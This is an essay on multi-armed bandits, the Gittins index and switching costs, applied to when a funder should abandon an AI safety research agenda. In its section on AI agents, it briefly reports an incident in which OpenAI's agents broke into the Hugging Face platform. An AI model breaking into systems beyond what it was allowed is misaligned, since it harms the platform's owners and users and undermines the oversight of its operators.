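# Switching costs in bandit models, and when to abandon a research agenda

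## Choosing a research agenda as a bandit problem

In a bandit problem, someone chooses repeatedly among several options and can learn what an option is worth only by trying it. The name comes from the slot machine, or one-armed bandit. A gambler faces a row of machines that pay out at different, unknown rates, and must give up plays on the machine that looks best so far to learn about the others. Herbert Robbins brought the problem into modern statistics in 1952, and the standard application became clinical trials, where the choice is which drug to give the next patient. Weber's Cambridge lecture, *Multi-armed Bandits and the Gittins Index Theorem*, adds the question of how to divide one's research time among open problems.

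Research funders face a problem of this kind when they choose an agenda, meaning any line of research that a funder or organization can support. Suppose a foundation has funded one AI safety agenda for six years, and a careful experiment now gives a discouraging but inconclusive result. Another group, with a different agenda, could use the money. The foundation can continue with its incumbent agenda, the one it funds now, or move to the alternative agenda, about which it knows less. The six years of grants are a sunk cost. The foundation can't recover that money whatever it decides, so the choice should depend on what each agenda can still produce and how much the foundation would learn by continuing.

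### The parts of the model

Banks and Sundaram (1994), in *Switching Costs and the Gittins Index*, describe the standard bandit problem. Each option, or arm, has a state. In every period the decision-maker picks one arm and receives a reward that depends on its state. That arm then moves to a new state with known probabilities, while the other arms stay in their current states. A reward received t periods from now is multiplied by βᵗ, where the discount factor β lies between 0 and 1. The decision-maker tries to maximize the expected total of these discounted rewards over an infinite number of periods.

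In most applications, the "state" is a belief rather than something physical. Scully and Terenin (2025), in *The Gittins Index*, use the example of a coin with an unknown chance of landing heads. Two numbers, a and b, describe everything the player knows about the coin, and the estimated chance of heads is a/(a+b). Each flip leaves the coin unchanged but updates the player's belief, adding one to a for heads or one to b for tails.

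For the foundation, an arm is an agenda, and its state is the foundation's current opinion of that agenda, given all the results so far. A period might be a year or a grant cycle. The reward is the value of the research produced in that period, which we can measure in units of one year's output from an agenda that works. With yearly periods and β = 0.9, output a year from now counts for 90 percent of output today, and one unit a year forever is worth 1/(1−β) = 10 units. The discount can reflect impatience or a 10 percent chance each year that the work stops mattering, since both have the same effect on the arithmetic.

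The assumption that arms stay frozen when not in use fits research least well. In the model, a funder can shelve an agenda for five years and find its prospects and open questions unchanged, whereas in a real field other groups keep publishing. The model also treats agendas as independent, so a funder learns nothing about one agenda from the failure of another. Finally, it assumes that a funder can learn about an agenda only by funding it. If a funder can study an agenda without backing it, the best policy no longer takes the simple form described below, as Lizzeri, Shmaya and Yariv (2024) showed for one class of bandits in *Disentangling Exploration from Exploitation*.

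### The Gittins index

John Gittins, whose doctoral thesis was about allocating resources in chemical research, found a way to give each arm a single number. Suppose a funder has only one agenda, and each year can either work on it or take a sure payment of λ. A funder who takes the payment learns nothing new about the agenda, so, as Weber points out, taking the payment will still look right every year after that. The funder therefore only has to decide when to stop working on the agenda. If λ is very small, the funder should work on the agenda, and if λ is very large, the funder should take the payment at once. The agenda's Gittins index is the value of λ in between at which the funder is indifferent between the two.

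Banks and Sundaram offer one final lump sum in place of the yearly payment, which changes the index only by the factor 1−β. Makowski, Piotrowski and Cieśliński (2026), in *The Gittins Index for a Transparent One-Armed Bandit*, describe the same quantity as a price: the most that it is worth paying, per period, for the right to go on with the arm. They also give the equivalent ratio. Write r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on for the rewards in successive periods, and τ for the period in which the funder stops. Then

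G = the largest possible value, over all stopping rules τ, of E[r₀ + βr₁ + … + β^(τ−1) r(τ−1)] / E[1 + β + … + β^(τ−1)].

The numerator is the expected discounted reward up to the stopping point, and the denominator is the expected discounted time up to that point. The index is therefore the highest average reward per unit of discounted time that a funder can get from the agenda by choosing when to quit. The decision to stop can depend only on what the funder knows at that time. For example, a stopping rule can tell the funder to quit after the first failed replication, but not just before it, because that would require knowing the result in advance.

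In 1974 Gittins and D. M. Jones published the theorem that made the index famous. If the arms are independent and change state only when played, the discounting is geometric and the horizon is infinite, then a strategy is optimal exactly when it always picks an arm with the highest current index. Glazebrook, Hodge and colleagues (2014), in *Stochastic scheduling*, describe the setting as the allocation of a single key resource among competing projects. Here, that resource is a funder's budget or a research leader's team. With ten agendas, each in one of a hundred possible states of belief, a direct solution has to deal with 100¹⁰ joint states. With the theorem, the funder needs only a thousand index values, a hundred for each agenda, and can calculate them separately for each agenda. In an anecdote of the mathematician Peter Whittle, an eminent colleague, asked what he would say to news of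 a solution, replies that the problem "is not of such a nature that it can be solved"; the story is repeated by Weber and by Scully and Terenin.

Weber's short proof shows where the assumption of free movement between arms is used. A gambler pays a fee for every period spent on an arm. The fee starts at the arm's index, defined as the most the gambler can pay and still break even on average. When poor results push the index below the fee, the house lowers the fee to the new index and never raises it again. On these terms, no strategy has expected rewards greater than its expected fees.

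Each arm has a falling sequence of fees, which is the same whenever the gambler plays the arm. Because early payments count for more, the discounted total is largest when the highest fees come first. In Weber's example, one arm has fees of 10, 10, 9, 5, 5, 3 and another has 20, 15, 7, 4, 2, 2, so the order that maximizes the total is 20, 15, 10, 10, 9, 7, 5, 5, 4, 3, 2, 2. A gambler who always plays the arm with the highest index pays the fees in this order and breaks even, and so earns the largest total of fees that any strategy could pay, which no strategy can exceed. This order requires six changes of arm in twelve periods, which do no harm only because changing is free.

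### An agenda that one year of work would settle

Banks and Sundaram use an arm simple enough to solve by hand. An agenda either succeeds forever, with a reward of 1 in every period, or fails forever, with a reward of 0. It succeeds with probability x, and one period of work reveals whether it succeeds or fails.

To find the index, set the sure payment λ beside it. Taking the payment forever is worth λ/(1−β). Working for one period leads to success with probability x, worth 1/(1−β), and to failure with probability 1−x. After a failure the funder has lost one period and takes the payment from then on, which is worth βλ/(1−β). The funder is indifferent when the two courses have equal value, and multiplying through by 1−β gives

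λ = x + β(1−x)λ, and therefore λ = x/(1−β(1−x)).

With x = 0.2 and β = 0.9, the index is 0.2/0.28, or about 0.71, although the expected reward is only 0.2. The index is higher because quitting after a failure reduces the expected time spent on the agenda without reducing the expected total reward. Someone bound to the agenda forever expects 2 units of reward (a 20 percent chance of 10) over 10 units of discounted time, an average of 0.2. Someone who quits on failure expects the same 2 units over 2.8 units of discounted time (10 with probability 0.2 and 1 with probability 0.8), an average of about 0.71.

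| Chance of success x | Index at β = 0.5 | Index at β = 0.9 | Index at β = 0.99 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.84 |
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.92 |
| 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.96 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.91 | 0.99 |

The more weight a researcher gives to future years, the more worthwhile it is to try an agenda with a small chance of success, because losing one year matters little compared with a chance at many good ones.

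Suppose the foundation's incumbent agenda reliably yields 0.5 a year and the alternative is an untested agenda with x = 0.2. Staying with the incumbent permanently is worth 5, and switching permanently is worth 2. Trying the alternative for a year and returning if it fails is worth 2 + 0.8 × 0.9 × 5 = 5.6. The extra 0.6 over the better permanent choice is option value, the value of being able to decide later with more information.

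The example favors exploration because a single year resolves all the uncertainty. When evidence arrives gradually, the premium is smaller. In Weber's table of indices for drug trials, also at β = 0.9, a drug with an estimated success rate of one half and hardly any data behind it has an index of 0.70, against 0.91 for the agenda with x = 0.5. The premium can still reverse a choice. Weber compares a drug with two successes and three failures to one with six successes and seven failures. The less-tested drug has a lower estimated success rate, 0.43 against 0.47, but a slightly higher index, so the next patient should get it.

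Uncertainty can also determine which of two untried options to try first. In an example from Scully and Terenin, a player holds a prize worth 10 and may pay 1 per box to open either or both of two boxes, keeping only the best prize at the end. Box A holds 14 with probability one half, box B holds 18 with probability one fifth, and each is otherwise empty. If the player could open only one box, A would be the better choice. With both available, the best plan is to open B first and then A only if B is empty. This gives an expected net payoff of 11.4, compared with 11.3 for the best plan that starts with A. The indices, 13 for B and 12 for A, give the right order without the need to compare every plan.

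*Exploit or Explore?* (Zhuo 2022) tests whether research organizations choose this way by fitting index models to the records of structural biology laboratories that the US National Institutes of Health supported with $1.3 billion over sixteen years. Each project was to determine the structure of one protein. About 98 percent of experimental trials failed, and 71 percent of the 335,553 projects got a single trial. The best-fitting model scored projects by an "upper confidence bound", which is cruder than the Gittins index. It adds to a project's estimated payoff an allowance for uncertainty that shrinks as trials accumulate. When Zhuo simulated the same laboratories without exploration, output fell by 51 percent and citations by 57 percent. These losses are only simulated, since no laboratory actually stopped exploring. The trials were small and numerous, about 35 a day at each of the four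 largest laboratories. A foundation with a handful of agendas gets far fewer tries and faces a higher switching cost each time it changes direction.

### When moving costs something

A funder who changes agendas has to wind up projects, hire or retrain people and wait for a new team to become productive. The switching cost, K, is everything lost by the move from now on, measured in years of output. Suppose K = 0.5 in the example, for a move in either direction. If the foundation tries the untested agenda, it loses 0.5 at once and, with probability 0.8, another 0.5 when it switches back a year later, an expected loss worth 0.36 today. The total of 0.86 exceeds the option value of 0.6, so the foundation should keep its current agenda, even though the untested one still has the higher index. Banks and Sundaram proved that with switching costs no index, meaning a rule that scores each arm separately,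 is optimal in every case.

With a switching cost, the best choice depends on which agenda the funder already backs, a property called hysteresis. Suppose a second foundation has the same beliefs but is already funding the untested agenda. Leaving at once is worth 5 − 0.5 = 4.5 to it, and working for a year before deciding is worth 2 + 0.8 × 0.9 × 4.5 = 5.24, so it also stays where it is. If moving were free, both foundations would back the untested agenda whenever x was above 0.09. At K = 0.5, a foundation on the reliable agenda moves only if x is above 0.24, and a foundation on the untested agenda leaves only if x is below 0.08. Between those values, in the band of inaction, each keeps funding its current agenda. A temporary change in x can therefore cause a lasting change in funding. If an unexpected paper raises x from 0.2 to 0.25, the foundation on the reliable agenda moves, and if a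 retraction then returns x to 0.2 before the new work has begun, it does not move back.

### What a discouraging result does to a belief

Most results shift a belief without settling it, and the shift is easiest to follow in odds. Odds are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, so 80 percent is odds of 4 to 1. The Bayes factor is the probability of the evidence under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other, and it multiplies the odds of the first hypothesis against the second. Suppose the foundation gave its incumbent agenda an 80 percent chance of working, and the bad experimental result had a 60 percent chance of occurring if the agenda is a dead end and a 20 percent chance if it is sound. The Bayes factor is 3 against the agenda, which divides its odds by 3, giving 4 to 3, or a probability of 57 percent. Another independent result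 of the same strength would lower that to 31 percent. If the first result had instead had a 60 percent chance under a dead end and a 50 percent chance under a sound agenda, the probability would have fallen only from 80 percent to 77.

An agenda's index can fall much more slowly than the belief that it will succeed. If one more year of work would settle whether the agenda succeeds, its index at β = 0.9 falls from 0.98 to 0.93 after the first bad result and to 0.82 after the second. That is still well above a reliable alternative at 0.5, so the foundation should stay even if there is no switching cost. The index stays this high only because the extra year would be decisive. If further work would never show whether the agenda was succeeding, its index after two bad results would be its expected reward, 0.31, and with no switching cost the foundation should leave.

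## Estimating what a switch would cost

The foundation in the example above faced a switching cost of half a year of output (K = 0.5). To estimate its own K, a foundation can make two forecasts for the alternative agenda. In the first, it assumes that a complete and experienced team could start tomorrow. In the second, it uses the team, tools and starting date it can expect. K is the gap between the two forecasts, plus the cost of closing down the incumbent agenda.

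This definition excludes the merits of the two agendas from K. If the incumbent is running out of good problems, the foundation should lower its forecast for the incumbent and leave K unchanged. The present team's skill already raises that forecast, so adding "lost expertise" to K as a separate item would count the same loss twice. K should include the loss only as a slower start on the alternative.

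### Costs of leaving and costs of entering

A foundation incurs the costs of leaving an agenda no matter which one it funds next. It has to give grantees notice and pay people while they write up unfinished experiments. It also loses some of their trust. Researchers who have seen a funder withdraw may ask for longer commitments next time, or take their best ideas elsewhere. Grantees bear part of these losses, but a funder who cares about research output should count that part too. Good Science Project's *The Value of Stability in Scientific Funding* describes how a late renewal can force a scientist to lay off a postdoctoral researcher, and includes one scientist's account of a year spent almost entirely on grant proposals.

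The costs of entering a new agenda come from hiring, retraining, new tools, and months without research. People are usually harder to replace than equipment. Fabian Waldinger's *Bombs, Brains, and Science* compares the Nazi dismissal of scientists from German universities with the Allied bombing of university buildings. In the short run, losing 10 percent of its scientists cut a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, while losing 10 percent of its facilities cut it by 0.05. Neither event resembles an orderly change of agenda, but the comparison suggests that a foundation should put more effort into estimating how long it would take to rebuild a team than into pricing its hardware.

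Compute contracts are easy to misclassify. If the foundation must pay a cloud provider for another year of computing time whether or not it switches, that payment is not a switching cost. If the alternative agenda needs different hardware, buying it is a cost of entering, and any money from reselling the old computing time reduces K.

Some entry costs depend on where the team starts. A group that studies deception in language models can move to a neighboring technical agenda with much the same code and staff, while a move to AI policy would require new people. A foundation considering several agendas therefore needs to estimate the entry cost of each separately, but it can use the same estimate of the cost of leaving. A broad team may also have lower switching costs. *Balancing Specialization and Adaptation in a Transforming Scientific Landscape* (2023), which follows 2,094 high-energy physicists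 from 2000 to 2019, reports that those with more varied knowledge and contacts changed direction more, although this is only an association.

If the alternative fails, the foundation pays to leave it and to re-enter the old agenda. Re-entry may be cheap after one year, when former staff still remember the work and might come back, but expensive after five. The foundation should estimate the cost of returning separately because it may never have to pay it. The calculation in the previous section already subtracts the expected cost of returning from the value of trying the alternative, so K should cover only the switch to the alternative.

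### Converting the costs into years of output

Suppose the foundation spends $2 million a year on its incumbent agenda, which reliably yields 0.5 units of output a year. Each unit costs $4 million, so if the foundation spends $400,000 on notice pay and final reports, it gives up 0.1 units of output. This conversion assumes that the foundation could have bought more research at the same price. If it is short of good researchers rather than money, a dollar is worth less than the conversion implies, and a month of a good researcher's time is worth more.

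Delays need a different calculation, because they postpone everything the alternative will ever produce. If the alternative is worth V once its team is up to speed, and the switch delays it by d years, the loss is

(1 − βᵈ) × V.

The untested agenda in the example, with its 20 percent chance of success, was worth 5.24 to a foundation already working on it, after allowing for the cost of switching back if it failed. At β = 0.9, a six-month delay reduces that value by 0.051 × 5.24, or about 0.27. The team might lose three months to hiring, when nobody does any research, and another three by working at half speed for the next six months.

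| Component | Type | Estimate | Cost in years of output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Notice pay and final reports | Leaving, lump sum | $400,000 | 0.10 |
| Damaged relations with grantees | Leaving, lump sum | A judgment | 0.05 |
| Hiring and retraining | Entering, delay | Six months | 0.27 |
| New tools and extra compute | Entering, lump sum | $300,000 | 0.08 |
| Total (K) | | | 0.50 |

A lump-sum cost doesn't depend on how good the alternative is, but the cost of a delay grows with the alternative's value. If the foundation were certain that the alternative would succeed, V would be 10, the same six-month delay would cost 0.51, and K would rise to 0.74. The foundation should still switch, since 10 − 0.74 is far more than the 5 it gets by staying. But it shouldn't estimate K once, for a weak alternative, and use that figure for every other agenda.

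If the present team kept working during the three months of hiring instead of sitting idle, it would produce about 0.13 units, and K would fall to 0.37.

Most of these entries are guesses, so the foundation should repeat the sum with low and high figures and see whether its decision changes. If the cost of returning is fixed at 0.5, staying is worth 5 and moving is worth 5.24 − K, so the foundation should move only if K is below 0.24. It should stay whether K is 0.4 or 0.8, but it needs to know whether the present team could retrain in a few weeks, because that could bring K close to 0.24.

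### Money already spent and the expertise it bought

Three hypothetical foundations have the same beliefs about the two agendas. The first spent $12 million over six years building its current team. The second has an equally good team but spent only $3 million, because another donor paid the rest. The third also spent $12 million, but its whole team resigned last month.

The first two should both stay, because each gets 5 by staying and 5.24 − 0.50 = 4.74 by moving. The extra $9 million that the first foundation spent is a sunk cost, so it does not enter the calculation.

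The third foundation has to hire and train people for whichever agenda it chooses. If that takes six months in both cases, the incumbent is worth 0.949 × 5 = 4.74 and the alternative is worth 0.949 × 5.24 = 4.97. Paying for new tools reduces the alternative to 4.90, and there is no team to wind up. The foundation should therefore try the untested agenda, even though it has spent as much on the incumbent as the first foundation has. Past spending affects the choice only through what it left behind, which for the first foundation is a team that can keep producing without a break.

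A research leader can ask what a new director who inherited the same staff, equipment and contracts, but had never seen the accounts, would do. A later section discusses the separate problem of how old commitments influence people's judgment.

### What happens when researchers change direction

A foundation's guess about retraining may be too optimistic, so it helps to look at what happened to researchers who changed direction. *The Pivot Penalty in Research* (Hill, Yin and colleagues, 2025) studied 25.8 million papers and 1.72 million patents. It compared the journals each paper cites with those the same researcher had cited in earlier work. The size of the pivot is one minus the cosine similarity of the two lists, a standard measure of overlap. It is 0 when the mix of journals stays the same and 1 when the lists have no journal in common. For example, a researcher whose earlier papers drew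 equally on journals A and B, and whose new paper draws equally on B and C, has made a pivot of 0.5. For patents, the study used technology classes instead of journals.

Of the papers with the smallest pivots, 7.4 percent were among the 5 percent most cited in their field and year, compared with 2.2 percent of those with the largest pivots. The impact of patents also declines as pivots get larger, and the decline has become steeper over the past five decades.

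When Hill and colleagues compared papers by the same researcher, the effect of a pivot was much smaller than the raw gap. Much of that gap therefore reflects differences between the people who make large pivots and the people who don't, and the data don't show that a team loses 70 percent of its output when it changes agenda. The within-researcher comparison is closer to what happens when a foundation moves an existing team, since the people stay the same and only the subject changes.

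The measure also describes single papers, while K depends on how long the loss lasts. Once a researcher has written several papers in a new area, later papers are compared with those too, so the measured pivot shrinks. The largest pivots involve an almost complete change of literature, which is a bigger step than most moves between technical agendas in AI safety.

A count of citations to published work would miss part of the cost of a switch, because it leaves out projects that failed before publication. Hill and colleagues found that preprints with large pivots were less likely to be published in a journal.

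The cases most like a foundation's problem involve researchers who were pushed to move because earlier findings in their area had proved unreliable. Hill and colleagues found a substantial penalty for these researchers too. Since they moved in response to news rather than from restlessness or a lack of success, this is evidence that pivoting itself causes some of the penalty. But the news may also have made their existing knowledge less valuable, and they would have suffered that loss even if they had stayed.

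In a report on an earlier version of the paper, *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), a referee praises the data and the breadth of the method but objects that the paper underexplores the benefits of pivoting. The referee suggests other explanations, such as the timing of rewards and changes in what journals prefer, and questions the use of journals instead of fields to measure distance. The timing of rewards matters for a funder with a long horizon because, if work in a new area takes longer to win recognition, an early citation count will make the pivot look worse than it was.

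Part of the penalty may come from other people's doubts rather than from lost skill. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) reports that applicants to doctoral programs who changed discipline faced a penalty in admissions, even though applicants at that stage have had little time to build expertise or a reputation. A letter from someone who publishes in the target field reduced the penalty by about three quarters, although the paper describes this evidence as only suggestive. Applicants who changed discipline and enrolled were less likely to graduate and no more likely to produce exceptional work. A foundation whose grantees will need journals, employers or other funders to accept them should allow for such doubts, and support from an established researcher in the new field may help them more than several months of training.

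The costs also vary with career stage. *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics* reports that highly productive scientists switched topics less than average in their first twelve years and more than average after that. One explanation it offers for the early pattern is that some young scientists switch because their area is too difficult to make progress in. Low output would then lead to switching, rather than result from it.

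Staying with an agenda can also reduce a researcher's impact. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) reports that machine learning researchers who kept to their earlier directions during the rise of deep learning after 2013 tended to publish more papers but have less impact. The loss built up gradually over the decade. It belongs in the forecast for the incumbent agenda, not in K, and a foundation that looked only at the pivot penalty would miss it.

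### What it takes to move a scientist

Kyle Myers, an economist at Harvard Business School, asked how much money scientists want before they will change direction. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, sometimes sets aside money for a narrow topic and invites proposals on it. Myers compared the topic of each call with the earlier publications of potential applicants, and looked at who applied. If a scientist passes up a large grant on an unfamiliar topic but applies for a smaller one close to their earlier work, that choice helps show how much money it would take to get them to switch.

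In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), Myers concludes that getting a scientist to work on even marginally different topics takes a substantial amount of expected funding. In the online appendix to the published article, Myers puts the figure at a fourfold increase in expected grant funding for one standard deviation of similarity. For someone who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys, that small step is roughly the difference between going on to a dengue vaccine in monkeys and going on to a DNA vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV. Similarity also matters far more than the size of the award. The American Economic Association, which publishes the journal, reports in its summary *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) that being in the top percentile of similarity has about 100 times the effect on applications of being at the 80th percentile.

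Dollar figures from this research need careful interpretation. The abstract of the 2018 draft, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), equated the fourfold increase with an extra $1 million a year, but the published abstract omits this figure. In *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented*, written before the paper was published, Myers estimated that a scientist would have to expect roughly $4 million to make a 30 percent change in direction. Both figures come from biomedicine, where a single piece of laboratory equipment often costs more than $100,000. A safety researcher who needs a laptop and rented computing time has less equipment to replace.

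None of these amounts is an estimate of K, because a larger grant also pays for more research. Myers measured the compensation that scientists require, which reflects both their taste for familiar problems and the work they would lose by moving. A funder can avoid paying part of it by finding people who already want to work on the alternative. The published article gives this approach some support, reporting that the extra cost of targeted grants may be more than offset because more productive scientists pursue them. The draft made a weaker claim, that the costs and benefits of directed and undirected research were quite similar.

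Myers also found that scientists who won targeted grants published more than comparable applicants who lost, and that their work moved closer to the funder's topic, but both effects faded after four to five years. A foundation that hires established researchers for a new agenda may therefore have to continue funding them to keep them on it, so its estimate of K should allow for more than one transition grant.

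### How far the evidence transfers to a funder's decision

Neither citations nor willingness to move measures the social value of research. *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science* (2025) notes that a unit of knowledge is hard to define, and quotes an older description of the scientific paper as "an elastic yardstick". In AI safety, a report showing that a popular monitoring method fails might keep a laboratory from relying on it and still attract few citations. A team that leaves a crowded subject for a neglected one could receive fewer citations while doing more valuable work.

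Scientists who choose to pivot also differ from those whose funder tells them to. Some volunteers are leaving because their work is going badly, which makes pivots look more harmful than they are. Others have an unusually good idea or the right collaborator waiting, which makes pivots look less harmful, and a team told to move may have neither advantage. Political pressure can also cause involuntary pivots. *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (2026) reports that scientists shifted to new topics in response to tensions between the United States and China. Such pressure can make established work riskier, so these moves are better evidence of whether scientists will pivot than of the switching cost to a funder whose old agenda remains open.

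The studies therefore give a foundation reasons to check its estimates, but they don't provide a figure it can use directly. A foundation should doubt a plan in which an experienced team reaches full speed on a distant topic within weeks. If the topic is nearby and the researchers want to move, the raw pivot penalty would greatly overstate the switching cost.

### Whether AI agents make switching cheaper

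Most of these data predate AI agents that can write code, run experiments and diagnose failures with little help. If an agent can set up an unfamiliar codebase in an afternoon, a team might retrain much faster than teams did in the past.

The most detailed figures come from OpenAI, which reported on its own researchers in November 2026 in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), in October agents completed, without human intervention, 46 percent of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent. OpenAI warned that researchers may also have changed which tasks they delegate, so better agents may not account for the whole rise. Success varied by type of work, from 79 percent for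 monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that runs and serves models. A foundation should therefore discount retraining costs according to the tasks the new agenda requires, rather than apply one discount to all retraining.

Choosing a direction still depends on people. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that staff whom OpenAI interviewed criticized the agents' research judgment. OpenAI's earlier report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), notes that high-level planning made up only a minimal share of what the company's agents wrote, and that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention. A newcomer to a field can get working code from an agent and still not know which experiment is worth running. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems,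 says that in AI research, agents may plausibly find good solutions to many textbook problems without being able to improve highly optimized methods at the frontier. If so, agents would shorten the early part of retraining more than the later part.

OpenAI's reports include an example of compute being redirected. In August 2026, the company imposed new security restrictions on work with its Astra model. Over the following week, compute allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent in the training workloads the company analyzed, but an increase for other models offset about 85 percent of the drop. This suggests that compute can move to other work within an organization in days. The figures don't measure whether the replacement work was as valuable.

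EconoTimes reports that OpenAI's tally of effort on safety and alignment rose 77 percent between January and September. OpenAI linked the rise to new hires, staff who shifted from other work, and the aftermath of a July incident in which its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. The tally measures effort, not results, so it doesn't show how productive the newcomers were. A small foundation also can't draw on thousands of colleagues who already share the same tools.

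Outside the large laboratories, the evidence is about how much people use agents. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that the number of people using OpenAI's Codex agent grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, and fastest outside its original audience of software developers. That fits the idea that agents let people attempt work outside their training, but it doesn't measure how well they do it. Some evidence also points the other way. FQxI's *Risky Business* reports that James Evans and colleagues studied 41 million papers and found that scientists who used AI published over three times as many papers, but that the tools favored established fields over new ideas. Agents might therefore help a team join an established agenda more than they help it start a new one.

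None of these measurements compares teams that used agents when changing agenda with similar teams that changed without them. Even if agents speed up research, they reduce K only where they shorten the transition, because K is measured in years of output. If agents double what everyone produces but hiring still takes three months, the foundation loses three months of the faster work, and K is the same as before.

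In the worked example, suppose agents cut the period of half-speed retraining from six months to two. The total delay falls from six months to four, and K falls from 0.50 to 0.41. Moving is then worth 4.83, still less than the 5 from staying. If agents removed the whole delay, including hiring, the remaining costs would be 0.23, and moving would be worth 5.01, barely more than staying.

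## Why the highest-index rule fails when switching is costly

Building an estimate of K into each agenda's score doesn't fix the highest-index rule. Banks and Sundaram showed that if a foundation scores each agenda separately and funds the one with the highest score, no way of scoring leads to the best choice in every case, even when all switches cost the same. They thought the question mattered because they found it hard to imagine a relevant economic decision in which switching is free.

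The proof doesn't depend on how the foundation calculates the score. An index here is any function that scores an agenda using only facts about that agenda, such as its current state, its possible rewards, and the costs of starting and leaving it. The index is optimal if funding the agenda with the highest score is the best policy in every bandit problem.

### An index has to record which agenda is in use

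If the cost of entering an agenda depends on which one a team is leaving, an index fails immediately. A technical agenda costs less for engineers to enter than for lawyers, so it has no single entry cost. Banks and Sundaram therefore study a simpler case, in which an index has a better chance. Each agenda has one exit cost and one entry cost, regardless of the other agenda in the switch. The cost of a switch is the old agenda's exit cost plus the new agenda's entry cost.

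Even in this case, an index based only on an agenda's prospects leads to wrong choices. Suppose one agenda has failed and will never produce anything, while a second has a 4 percent chance of success, which makes it worth 0.4 years of output at β = 0.9. Leaving either agenda costs 0.5 years of output, and entering is free. A foundation choosing for the first time should take the second agenda, so that agenda must have the higher index. But a foundation already on the failed agenda should stay there, because leaving would cost more than the second agenda is worth. The indices are the same in both situations, so the highest-index rule would make this foundation switch.

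If two agendas are otherwise identical, continuing the one in use is always better because it avoids the switching cost. Banks and Sundaram's theorem therefore covers indices that can depend on whether an agenda is in use. Each agenda gets two scores, one for when the foundation is working on it and one for when it is idle.

### Turning the cost of leaving into a cost of entry

The proof begins by eliminating leaving costs. If leaving an agenda costs d, the foundation can imagine paying d on entry instead and getting (1−β)d back each year it stays. After t years, those receipts have a present value of d(1−βᵗ), so the net cost is βᵗd, the present value of paying d on departure.

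At β = 0.9, the foundation's leaving cost of 0.15 becomes an entry charge of 0.15 and a receipt of 0.015 a year. If the foundation leaves after three years, the receipts have a present value of 0.041. The net cost is then 0.109, which equals the discounted leaving cost, 0.15 × 0.9³.

The agenda in use at the start is an exception, because the foundation collects the yearly receipts without having paid the charge. This adds d to the value of every plan, so it doesn't affect which plan is best. Any problem with leaving costs is therefore equivalent to one with only entry costs, and K is an entry cost in the rest of the argument.

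### The scores that an optimal index would need

Reliable agendas are the easiest to score. At β = 0.9, paying K = 0.5 once is equivalent to giving up 0.05 a year forever, so a foundation on a reliable agenda that yields 0.5 a year should move to another reliable agenda only if the new one yields more than 0.55. An optimal index has to rank reliable agendas by this rule. Since only the order of the scores matters, Banks and Sundaram can set the score of a reliable agenda in use to its yearly output, a. Its score when idle is then a − (1−β)K.

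An untested agenda can now be scored by comparing it with reliable ones. Suppose again that one year of work reveals whether it succeeds forever or fails forever, and that its chance of success is x. The foundation is on a reliable agenda, entering the untested one costs E, and returning to the reliable one costs R. Staying is worth a/(1−β). Trying the untested agenda, and returning if it fails, is worth

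−E + x/(1−β) + β(1−x)(a/(1−β) − R).

The untested agenda's idle score must be the value of a at which these two are equal, which is

a = [x − (1−β)(E + β(1−x)R)] / (1 − β(1−x)).

This rules out an optimal index if entry costs differ between agendas, because R is the cost of entering the other agenda. With x = 0.2, β = 0.9 and E = 0.5, an optimal index would have to give the untested agenda a score of 0.54 if returning to the incumbent is free and 0.41 if returning costs 0.5. If the incumbent yields 0.5, the foundation should try the untested agenda in the first case but not the second, although the untested agenda is the same in both.

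A referee suggested to Banks and Sundaram that an optimal index might still exist if every switch cost the same. R would then equal E, and the formula would depend only on the agenda's own properties and a cost common to all agendas. To rule out an optimal index in this case too, they needed the score of an untested agenda that is already in use.

A foundation working on such an agenda can leave at once for a reliable one, or continue for a year and leave only if the agenda fails. The second plan postpones the cost of entering the reliable agenda, or avoids it if the current agenda succeeds. Comparing the two plans gives a score of x/(1 − β(1−x)), which is the ordinary Gittins index for free switching. K drops out because both plans include the same reliable agenda at the same entry cost.

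### The counterexample

Banks and Sundaram set both β and K to 1/2. An agenda that succeeds is then worth 2. The incumbent has a 3/17 (about 18 percent) chance of success, and the alternative has a 27/50 (54 percent) chance. One year of work on either agenda would show whether it succeeds.

By the formulas above, any optimal index must give the incumbent a score of 3/10 (0.300) and the alternative a score of 93/308 (about 0.302). A funder who follows the index therefore switches at once.

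Switching at once is worth 2 × 0.54 − 0.5 = 0.580. If the alternative then fails, the funder won't go back, because it would have to pay 0.5 to restart an agenda worth only 2 × 3/17 = 0.353. The other plan is to work on the incumbent for one more year and switch only if it fails. The incumbent contributes 0.353, and there is a 14/17 chance that the funder will then make the switch worth 0.580, one year later. The total is

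0.353 + 14/17 × 1/2 × 0.580 = 0.592.

Staying for a year is therefore better, and the highest-index rule makes the wrong choice. The funder should find out whether the incumbent works before paying to leave it. If the incumbent succeeds, the funder never pays the switching cost, and if it fails, the alternative is still available on the same terms. If the funder switched first, it would in effect abandon the incumbent without learning whether it works.

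The error comes from the alternative's score of 0.302. Banks and Sundaram calculated it by comparing the alternative with a reliable agenda that yields 0.302 a year, which a funder would want to return to after a failure. The chance to return adds 0.024 to the value of trying the alternative. The actual incumbent isn't worth returning to, so the funder doesn't gain that 0.024. Without it, the alternative would score 0.290, below the incumbent's 0.300.

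But lowering the score to 0.290 would cause a different mistake. A funder on a reliable agenda yielding 0.295 a year should try the alternative, but with the lower score it would stay. The right score depends on whether the funder would ever want to return to its present agenda, and an index can't include that because it must be calculated from one agenda alone.

### The same failure with the foundation's numbers

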